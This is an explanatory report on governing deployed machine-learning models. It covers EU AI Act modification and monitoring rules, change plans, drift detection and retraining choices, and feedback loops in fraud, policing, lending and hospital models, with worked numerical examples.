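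Under the 2026 amendments, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists by name, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports delays of sixteen and twelve months, respectively.

### Four changes to a hiring tool

CERRE tests the definition on a hypothetical hiring tool, which, unlike the bank's fraud model, falls under the high-risk rules. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then also uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them.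 Because the retailer made the changes, it would then legally become the provider and have to do the new assessment itself.

CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves the answers open.

In the first case, the retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises, without changing the software or its data. The vendor assessed the tool against the skills needed for entry-level shop work, and a ranking that works for shelf-stackers may be useless for accountants. The change probably counts as a new purpose, unless the vendor's assessment covered other jobs from the start. CERRE notes that the law is unclear when a purpose expands within a single listed use, as it does here, where both the old and new uses are recruitment.

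In another case, the HR department retrains the model at intervals on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind, but the differences in the tool's performance between demographic groups may shift slightly. If the vendor planned for this and set limits on the shift, the retraining should be routine. Without a plan, the retailer would have to judge after each run whether the shift affected compliance, possibly without the vendor's original test data.

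The retailer might instead leave the model alone and use the vendor's settings page to change how heavily the tool weighs each skill and lower the score needed to make the shortlist. No code or training data changes, yet different people get interviews. The vendor foresaw that customers would use the settings page, but it may have tested only the default settings. It could solve much of the problem by testing a range of settings and blocking any outside it.

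The hardest case is when a vendor has built its tool on another company's language model and replaces that model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The vendor could easily foresee switching models, but the recital requires the provider to have assessed the change, and nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. The vendor could have set in advance the tests that any new model must pass, much as FDA plans do. The guidelines should clarify whether this is enough under the Act. The tests would need to be thorough, because Yu and colleagues saw many correct grades turn wrong after some model updates.

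CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition of a substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and they would benefit from that reading. CERRE recognises the danger of many small changes adding up. It suggests that authorities consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, and weigh this against the extra work for firms.

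### A sample plan

A change plan for the hiring tool could fit in one paragraph. The figures are invented:

> The vendor may retrain the ranking model up to four times a year, on the latest twelve months of applications for entry-level shop jobs, with the same input columns and training method. Before each release, it tests the new version on 2,000 recent applications, from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, which recruiters have graded without seeing any scores. The tool shortlists the top 600. The percentage of suitable applicants in this shortlist may be at most two points lower than the first approved version achieves on the same test. The lower of the shortlisting rates for women and men must be at least 90% of the higher one. At most 10% of applicants may get a different result than they do from the current version. The vendor may make two attempts at each update and must give customers 30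 days' notice of a release. This plan does not cover other jobs, new types of data, new functions or a different language model.

Suppose the recruiters grade 400 of the 2,000 applicants as suitable, and the first approved version shortlists 320 of them, or 80%. The vendor retrains the model in March and again in June:

| | Limit | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | At least 312 | 318 | 326 |
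| Women and men shortlisted | | 290 and 310 | 270 and 330 |
| Lower rate divided by higher rate | At least 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Applicants with a different result | At most 200 | 120 | 170 |

The March version is within the plan, so the vendor can release it after giving notice. The June version finds more suitable applicants than any earlier one, but it falls outside the plan because it shortlists too few women. The vendor can make its second attempt, keep the March version or carry out a new assessment. A new language model would fall outside the plan even if it passed every test.

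Some versions will fail by chance. If the tool treated women and men exactly alike, a test of this size would still show a ratio below 0.90 about one time in eight. A gap as wide as June's would turn up by chance in fewer than one test in 200. The vendor could reduce false alarms by testing on more applications. The cap on attempts is needed because a vendor that kept retraining with new random seeds would eventually get a version that passed by chance.

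The two-point allowance applies to the whole life of the plan, because the reference is always the first approved version.

A vendor may also want to try a new version on a small share of real applicants, as the bank does with its small release. CERRE points out that this is legally uncertain for a high-risk system. An authority could treat the trial as research, or as the release of a modified system, which might need a new assessment first. The Act's separate procedure for tests in real conditions requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of participants. An update within an approved change plan should avoid the problem, since it is not a substantial modification.

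### A permitted update that upsets other systems

In another CERRE example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and each system passes its results on:

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death or major complications before an operation | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | Risk rating from A |
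| C | Warns ward staff when a patient gets worse | Risk class from A |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | Probability of deterioration from C |

The vendor of A recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's change plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores.

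This could cause harm. Suppose C uses sensitive alarms for patients whose risk is above 10%, and less sensitive ones for everyone else to spare nurses needless alerts. Suppose also that the old version of A put an 80-year-old woman's risk at 12%, and the new version puts it at 8%. The new figure may well be more accurate, but C now classes her as low-risk and alerts the nurses later if she gets worse, and D may release her bed sooner. C's vendor has changed nothing, and may not know that A has changed.

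A change plan usually covers one product, so it can miss an update's effects on other companies' devices. The FDA asks makers to consider how an update affects the other functions of the same device. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The rule is for deciding whether the Act's high-risk duties apply. CERRE considers it unclear who should be responsible for a modification that arises from the links between systems.

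The hospital is best placed to catch the problem, because it knows how the systems connect. Before it accepts the update, it could run both versions of A on past patients' records, pass the scores to C, and count the patients whose alarms would have come later with the new version. It can do this only if A's vendor tells it about the update beforehand. The vendor could also help by adding a limit to its own plan, such as a maximum share of patients who may change risk class.

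### What a buyer can require of its supplier

The EU Act does little to guarantee such a warning. According to CERRE, the Act contains almost nothing on how companies should notify one another of modifications, and it does not seem to require a firm that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider.

Suppliers have some duties to share information, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) spells out more fully than the original Act did. If the retailer modifies its hiring tool so heavily that the retailer becomes the provider, the vendor must give it the technical documentation, disclose the tool's known limitations and ways it can fail, and allow access for testing. The vendor of a high-risk tool must also have a written agreement with the supplier of each component, including any language model. The agreement must specify the information, access and help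 the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

A company that forbids customers to turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to help those who do so anyway. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a company still needs a written agreement when its system becomes a component of a high-risk product. A vendor of hiring tools that plans to build on a general-purpose chatbot should therefore read the chatbot's terms first.

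The written agreement on components is between the vendor and its own suppliers, and the retailer is not a party to it. The retailer has to get what it needs through its purchase contract. It could ask for:

- notice of every change to the model, including changes to a language model underneath it, at least 30 days ahead
- a copy of the change plan, and the test results for each update, broken down by group
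- access to the new version before release, so that it can run its own test cases
- continued use of the old version for some months, so that it can delay an update or go back
- a version number in the record of every decision
- the right to leave without penalty if an update falls outside the plan

The version number costs almost nothing, and it lets the retailer work out later which model rejected a particular applicant. The right to keep the old version is likely to cost more, because the vendor has to run and maintain two models at once. The vendor may be unable to honor that right if the language model's developer retires the old version, so it needs a matching promise from the developer.

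A small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still keep a few hundred past applications with known good answers and run them through the tool every month. This costs little and would reveal a large unannounced change, though not a subtle one.

Notice periods need an exception for emergencies. If someone finds a way to extract applicants' personal data from the tool, the vendor should fix it that day. The contract can allow this if the vendor tells its customers within a day and runs the full set of tests afterwards.

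## Monitoring a live model and deciding when to retrain

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the world stops resembling its training data. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. A retailer that reruns a few hundred old applications through its hiring tool every month will notice if the vendor has changed the tool, but not if the applicants have changed.

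### What the bank can see, and when

Once the fraud model is live, information about it arrives at very different speeds:

| What the bank watches | When it knows | What it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts, countries and missing values | Within minutes | Broken data feeds, new spending habits |
| Scores and refusals | Within minutes | A sudden jump in refusals |
| Cardholders' answers about blocked payments | Within days | A fall in precision |
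| Customers' reports of theft | Up to 90 days | A fall in recall |

Suppose the October 2026 candidate passes the gate and takes over on 1 November. The bank cannot finish counting the thefts the model missed in November until 28 February 2027. By then the bank has retrained three times, on 1 December, 1 January and 1 February. It trains only on payments at least 90 days old, so even the February run's data stops at 31 October, the day before the October version took over, and none of the three new versions could learn from that version's mistakes.

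Label delays are normal. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision.

The bank can get an earlier hint by comparing the reports for each month after the same number of days. If customers usually report 600 of a month's 1,000 missed thefts within 30 days, and they report 780 of November's in that time, November's total will probably be near 1,300. This assumes that customers notice the new thefts as quickly as the old ones.

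Another method estimates performance from the scores alone. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 10,000 blocked payments with an average score of 0.40 should contain about 4,000 frauds, and the bank can work this out the same day. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that drift can make the scores inaccurate. If thieves find a trick that the model scores at 0.001, the estimate misses nearly all of the resulting fraud.

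### Two kinds of drift

In December, customers spend more and shop in unfamiliar places. The mix of payments changes, but a payment of any given kind is about as likely to be fraudulent as before, so a fraud model's scores remain accurate. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques* (2026) calls this covariate shift. Concept drift is a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. For example, thieves might start buying gift cards at supermarkets in small amounts. These payments look like the ones honest customers have always made, but a larger share of them are now fraudulent, so the model's low scores are wrong.

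Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of the inputs, and concept drift changes P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. The bank can measure P(x) immediately, but it needs outcomes to measure P(y | x). Studies cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation* found that methods that don't use labels cannot detect concept drift unless the inputs change too.

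### The population stability index

Credit scorers commonly measure changes in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bands and compare each band's share now, *p*, with its share in a reference period, *q*:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

For the fraud model's scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Score band | Share at release (q) | Share now (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
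|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.0154 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.047 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a large one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these levels to a book by Lewis, while *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper level at 0.2. The value in the example is below both levels, although the share of high-scoring payments has grown by half.

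The levels also stay the same whatever the sample size. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (*k* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*) by chance, for *k* bands and samples of *n* and *m* cases. With ten bands and two samples of 100 payments, that is about 0.18, enough to set off an alert. With two samples of a million, it is about 0.00002. An empty band in one sample makes the index infinite.

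The index can stay low while the model fails. Suppose thieves switch methods, and 1,500 of the 4,000 frauds the model used to catch each month move from the high band to the low one. Recall falls from 80% to 50%. But 1,500 payments in a million barely change the share of payments in each band, so the index is only about 0.00003.

A high value can be harmless. Suppose the bank's cards start working on city buses, which adds a million small fares a month, all with low scores. The bands move from 70/20/10% to 85/10/5%, and the index rises to 0.13. The model scores every other payment as before.

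In real fraud data, too, changed inputs do not always mean worse results. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 online transactions and found that 190 of the 428 input columns had shifted between the earlier and later halves, but performance did not fall consistently.

### How quickly models get worse

How quickly a model goes stale depends heavily on the task. In a fraud study, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 scores of all the models, including the retrained ones, fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. The retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the one that was never updated. The largest fall came when the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. Precision tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer, even if the model is no worse at telling fraud from legitimate payments, so staleness may explain only part of the decline.

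Shop sales are much more stable than fraud patterns. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. For most of the models, a year without retraining worsened the main accuracy measure by less than 5%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining improved accuracy. Demand was stable in both datasets, and shoppers do not try to evade a sales forecast the way thieves try to evade a fraud model.

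Hospital data can change suddenly. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, where admission sources, patient groups and laboratory tests shifted. The researchers detected these shifts without labels, and updating the model in response significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Calendar, alert or cost estimate

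A team can retrain on fixed dates, when an alert goes off, or when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. Dasari writes that most teams rely on habit, retraining every night, after an alarm or when somebody notices a problem. According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), teams often use fixed schedules or fixed drift thresholds, and a setting that works in one period may trigger too many or too few updates in another. Both accounts are researchers' impressions of industry, which are weaker evidence than a survey.

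Dasari compared calendars and alerts in 3,933 simulated runs, allowing 5, 10 or 20 retrainings in each. On artificial data that changed halfway through, a simple model with fixed parameters between retrainings had these average accuracies after the change:

| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
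| When errors passed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test found a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Chance variation often triggered the error limit and used up the allowed retrainings before the real change. The statistical test missed most gradual changes. Alerts did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that advantage could have been luck. A firm with no strict cap on retraining would lose less from false alarms.

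Dasari also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately, and expects delays to make alerts perform even worse. With immediate outcomes, a model that adjusted itself after each one did about as well without any full retraining, but the bank's outcomes arrive too late for that approach.

A fixed retraining schedule can fail when approvals are slow. In Dasari's simulations, a new retraining could not start until the previous one had finished. When each took 520 steps and one was due every 500, the model missed every other update. The bank's monthly schedule has the same problem if silent running takes two weeks and the small release takes a month. The bank must either overlap the trials of successive candidates or accept updating the model only every two months.

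Retraining only when a detector signals drift can save a lot of work if the detector suits the data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs. Retraining with the best detector for each dataset used about 40% less energy than a fixed schedule on one dataset and less than 10% less on the other two, without losing accuracy. On data from Alibaba, one detector never found any drift, so the model was as inaccurate as one that was never retrained. On data from Google, two detectors went off so often that they used more energy than the schedule. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), retraining on alerts nearly matched daily retraining on financial and web-traffic data but did much worse on heart signals, where differences between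 patients can mask the drift.

A cost estimate puts errors and retraining in the same unit, money. Suppose a full run through the pipeline and the gate costs the bank 20,000 euros, and an average theft costs it 150 euros. A new version then has to catch about 134 more frauds over its life to pay for itself. That means raising recall by 2.7 percentage points if the bank replaces the version after a month, or by 0.9 points if the bank keeps it for three months. A full estimate would also count wrongly refused payments.

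The bank must predict how well a model will do before training it, which is difficult. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, did this by fitting a simple forecast to the results of a handful of earlier models. Across a range of retraining costs, their method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, with expensive retraining, it retrained 0.1 times per trial on average and came within 1% of the lowest possible total cost. A standard drift detector retrained about once per trial regardless of the retraining cost, and its total cost was 22% above the minimum. The method uses results up to the previous period, but the bank's complete results would be three months old.

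Recalibration can also replace some retraining, at lower cost. It keeps the model but corrects its scores. If 10% of payments scored 0.2 now turn out to be fraudulent, for example, the bank reads 0.2 as 0.1. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a combination of retraining and recalibration on 1.35 million loans. They retrained only after severe drift, and recalibrated after moderate drift if the scores had become unreliable. This cost about 73% less than retraining every year, though the model ranked borrowers modestly worse. But they assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, and they chose their thresholds after seeing all nine years of results.

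For the bank, I expect a fixed retraining schedule combined with alerts to work best, because thieves change methods often and the bank learns outcomes late. An alert should start an investigation rather than a training run.

### Responding to an alert

Suppose the number of payments the model refuses in one country doubles overnight. Staff first look for the cause by checking whether a data feed has broken, whether the jump began with a new release, and whether one shop or type of payment accounts for it. They also read a sample of the refused payments. Meanwhile, they can restrict the model's use, for example by sending that country's refusals to investigators or going back to a written rule there.

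What they find determines what to do next:

| Finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New bus fares have changed the mix of payments | Keep the model and update the index's reference period | The model still works |
| A shop sends its amounts in the wrong currency | Restrict use for that shop until someone repairs the feed | Retraining would teach the model the wrong amounts |
| The fault began with the latest release | Roll back | The previous model did not have the fault |
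| Thieves have a new method, with hundreds of confirmed cases | Retrain | The model has enough examples to learn from |
| Thieves have a new method, with a dozen confirmed cases | Restrict use by adding a written rule | A dozen cases are too few to learn from |
| Even retrained versions do no better than simple rules | Retire the model | It no longer earns its cost |

In an emergency retraining, the bank has to break its 90-day rule to teach the model a new method of theft quickly. If only 200 of 500 victims have reported the theft so far, the model learns that the new method is mostly safe. The bank can reduce this error by training without recent unconfirmed payments that resemble the confirmed thefts.

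Waiting for more evidence also has drawbacks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) tested a policy that could raise an alert or roll back as well as retrain. On all five data streams with known drift dates, the policy retrained less often before the drift began than a simpler two-choice policy did, but its overall results were as good or better on only one of them.

### When rollback fails

A rollback restores the old model but not the conditions it worked in. Suppose the bank finds a fault in February and returns to a version from the previous summer. That version caught 80% of thefts when it was new, but thieves have changed their methods since, and it might catch only 70% of February's. If the faulty model still catches 74%, the rollback lets more thefts through.

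Thieves may also have given up a method that the newer model blocked but the old one missed, and they can return to it once the old model is back. Other systems may have adapted to the newer model too. In the hospital example, the vendor of the ward alarms might have adjusted them to the new surgical risk scores, so restoring only the old scores would make the alarms wrong again.

Even a rollback that works as planned can restore an old problem, as OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o did.

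The bank can prepare by letting the previous model keep scoring live payments silently for a few months after its replacement. Staff can then compare the two models on recent confirmed frauds before switching back. The comparison is imperfect because the live model's refusals affect which outcomes the bank sees.

### The duty to monitor in EU law

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the AI system interacts with others, as in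 the hospital. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

Recital 155 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, describes monitoring as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning after release.

The article sets no measures, alert levels or retraining intervals. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the template as voluntary. A provider that tracked only the population stability index could claim to be monitoring its system, but it would struggle to show that the system was still accurate.

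Customers hold much of the evidence. When a retailer uses a hiring tool, the vendor can see applications and scores, but only the retailer learns how the people it hired performed, perhaps a year later. Under Article 72, deployers, the organisations using a system, "may" provide data, so the vendor should secure access to the data in its sales contract.

The duty's start date is less clear. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products with their own safety laws. But the requirements that providers must monitor against do not apply to those products until August 2028, so it is uncertain what providers must check before then.

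Article 72 does not require the invented bank to monitor its fraud model, because that model is not high-risk. If the bank develops its own credit-scoring model, the article does apply, and the bank may build the monitoring into the risk controls that financial law already requires, provided those controls protect people equally well.

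## How a model's decisions distort its own training data

Drift can come from outside, as when thieves find a new trick, but a model can also cause it. For example, when a credit-scoring model helps decide who gets a loan, the lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 published works, call a shift "endogenous" when it results from using the model. A drift alert doesn't show whether a shift is endogenous, but the response should differ, because retraining on data that the current model has skewed can make the next model worse.

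### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what the model's decision changes. The last column applies their classes to the invented bank:

| Loop | What the decision changes | A typical case | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be scored | People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, so its new training data contains even fewer such accents | Customers with many refused payments move to another bank |
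| Individual | What people are really like | News recommendations shift readers' opinions | Thieves switch to smaller amounts |
| Feature | What the model can observe about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Each refusal adds to the card's count of recent refusals |
| Outcome | What happens next | A high interest rate makes a "risky" borrower more likely to default | A thief gives up when the bank asks for a passcode, so the bank records no fraud |
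| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Hiring software learns only about the people the firm hired | Blocked payments never run their course |

Several loops can operate at once, and lending can involve all five. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people change their behaviour on purpose to get a better decision, as the thieves do.

Feedback can do harm, but it can also correct a model's errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website with 1,000 users in two groups and a model that decided whom to show a certain video. In one run, users who got no recommendation left the site, and the group with less interest in the video shrank from 504 users to 89. In another, the model initially underestimated one group's interest, and data on that group's clicks gradually corrected the error.

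### Three fraud rates from one month

The bank knows that 4,000 of its 10,000 blocked payments were fraudulent because it asks the cardholders. Many organisations, such as lenders, have nobody to ask. Without the cardholders' answers, the data team's two easy options would be to leave the blocked payments out of the training data or to count them all as fraud.

| Training data | Frauds recorded | Payments | Fraud rate |
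|---|---|---|---|
| Approved payments only | 1,000 | 990,000 | 0.10% |
| All payments, with every blocked one counted as fraud | 11,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% |
| All payments, with true outcomes | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

A model trained only on approved payments would give scores about five times too low on average. The bank could correct the average if it knew the true fraud rate, but it could not easily make up for the absence of the 4,000 frauds that the old model detected. The training data would contain only the 1,000 frauds it missed.

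Suppose every blocked payment was for gift cards bought abroad at night. The new training data contains no such payments, so the new model has to extrapolate from similar ones, such as gift cards bought at home in the afternoon, which are mostly genuine. It might let all 10,000 through. At 150 euros each, the 4,000 thefts would cost 600,000 euros a month. Because labels take 90 days to arrive, monthly retraining would take about four months to correct the problem, unless staff stepped in sooner. The next model would then block these payments, removing them from the data again, and the cycle could repeat.

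Counting every blocked payment as fraud has the opposite effect. The new model learns that night-time gift card purchases are always fraudulent, when the true share is 40%. It copies the old model's decisions, including 6,000 mistakes, and no later evidence can correct them because a block always counts as correct.

The release gate would not help, since its test data would contain the same labels. The current model would appear to have 100% precision and 91% recall, when the true figures are 40% and 80%. A candidate that blocked all 5,000 real frauds and nothing else would appear to catch only 45% of fraud, so the bank would reject it.

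Partial answers help a lot. If cardholders respond for 80% of the blocked payments and the unanswered ones are similar, leaving them out gives a fraud rate of 0.42% and counting them as fraud gives 0.62%. The true rate lies between the two.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Some police forces use software to forecast where crime will occur and send patrols there. Unlike the bank, which learns most about the payments it leaves alone, police learn most about the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied the consequences in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

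In a simple example, one officer covers two districts, red and black. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, in the colour of the district where it happened. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records anything in the other district that day.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

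Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in the red district and 11% of the time in the black one. If half the balls are black, the chance that the next new ball is black is:

(0.5 × 0.11) ÷ (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 52.4%

Once 52.4% of the balls in the urn are black, the next ball added has a 54.8% chance of being black. This chance is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share keeps rising, and the share of patrols sent to the district the black balls represent approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be in proportion to crime, which would mean sending 52.4% of them to that district.

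When districts are this similar, patrols approach the limit very slowly. Ignoring random variation, the black district's record grows roughly in line with the red district's record raised to the power 1.1. If the records start equal, the black district gets 90% of patrols only once the red district's record has reached about 3.5 billion times its starting size.

A wider gap in crime rates between two districts makes patrols converge faster on the busier one. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, estimated from health surveys. Each old record had a 1% chance of being dropped each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier district, which should have received 56.7% of them based on its share of incidents. The researchers report similar results when they kept all the old records.

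Residents also report crimes, and they do so wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run split when the forecast uses both sources. For the two Oakland districts it gives:

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to the busier district |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One tenth | 78% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 57% |

Giving even moderate weight to residents' crime reports removes most of the distortion, provided that those reports reflect the true crime rate. This condition is hard to meet for drug offences because they seldom have a victim who calls the police.

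The team also ran the forecasting method behind PredPol, a commercial product, on the Oakland data. Over 300 simulated years, the split varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

Evidence from real policing is less direct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation that found the PredPol software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A runaway feedback loop could explain this, but so could biased arrest records that predate the software.

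### When repeated retraining settles down

Under some conditions, retraining leads to a stable model, which further retraining does not change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out these conditions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. A model is stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from its own use.

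Their condition combines three quantities:

- Sensitivity (ε) is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The researchers measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another.
- Smoothness (β) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Training follows this slope to adjust the parameters.
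- Convexity (γ) describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high value means a steep-sided bowl, in which a small shift in the data barely moves the bottom.

Each retraining then brings the model closer to the stable point:

new distance ≤ (ε × β ÷ γ) × old distance

If the ratio in brackets is below 1, each retraining shrinks the distance and there is exactly one stable point. At 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance. At 0.9, up to 35% of the original distance can remain after ten retrainings. At 1 or above, retraining may never settle.

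A lender provides a simple example. Suppose it charges a group of borrowers more interest when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher rate causes some of them to default. The share who default is 10% plus half the predicted share. If the lender trains on squared error, smoothness and convexity are both 2 and sensitivity is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5:

| | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Distance from the stable 20% |
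|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 15% | 10 points |
| After one retraining | 15% | 17.5% | 5 points |
| After two | 17.5% | 18.75% | 2.5 points |
| After three | 18.75% | 19.4% | 1.25 points |

When the model predicts a 20% default rate, 20% of borrowers default, so monitoring would show nothing wrong. Yet the model's forecasts cause half of those defaults. If the lender predicted no defaults and charged the lowest rate, only 10% would default. The average squared error would also be lower, at 0.10 instead of 0.16. Retraining cannot reach this better model because each run fits the latest data without accounting for how the next model will change them.

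Perdomo and colleagues' general result is that the stable model and the best one are close together if the data react weakly enough. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful. They constructed a case in which the stable model is the worst possible one whenever the ratio is between 0.5 and 1. With a ratio of 0.75 and a convexity of 2, a model whose single parameter is 1 has a loss of −0.5, where lower is better. Retraining moves the parameter to 0.75 and then to 0.56, and the loss rises to −0.28 and then to −0.16. Each new model performs worse in use than its predecessor, even though it fits its predecessor's data as well as possible.

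The theorem also has strict conditions. If any of them fails, convergence is not guaranteed, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), and Perdomo and colleagues construct counterexamples for each condition. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so the theorem does not cover the bank's fraud model. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but thieves keep inventing new methods even when the model stays the same.

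### Warnings that work

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a hospital model predicts which patients' blood pressure will fall dangerously, and without extra treatment this would happen to 40 of every 100 high-risk patients. Doctors treat all 100, and it happens to only 10. The risk in the records now appears to be 10%, so a model retrained on them no longer flags patients like these. Doctors stop the extra treatment, and the number of dangerous falls returns to 40 in every 100. The next model will flag such patients again.

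*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that even without retraining, a model appears to overestimate risk when its predictions lead to successful treatment. A team that monitors only accuracy might therefore withdraw a model that works.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects using records of 130,000 real intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers chose how often warnings changed what happened to patients in the simulation. The 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, gives the details.

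In one scenario, the team divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They applied it to the next period and changed some outcomes as if doctors had acted on its warnings. At the lowest setting, they changed 5% of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records, with the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths.

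After one retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model raised false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. Prevented deaths may not explain the whole fall in specificity, because the team also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had correctly cleared, and recorded 1% of them as deaths. The published paper reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These appear to be relative losses, since the preprint describes the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 as 38.6%.

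A model can also spoil the data for a different model that the hospital builds later. In another scenario, doctors used a model that warned of kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the records for a later mortality model, 404 were linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct warnings had prevented harm, 185 of those 404 patients would have survived. The mortality model trained on records altered in this way had a specificity of 0.54, compared with 0.63 when trained on unaltered records. In the third scenario, doctors used both models at once, and acting on one model's warning changed the condition that the other had scored. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

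Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that maintained the models' performance in every case. They acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how well the advice will work.

Predictions can also make themselves come true. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts death, after which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The death is recorded as a correct prediction, and retraining strengthens that prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines a single model that a hospital starts using and never updates. The model can harm patients while remaining accurate, and if it gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that may be a sign that it is helping them.

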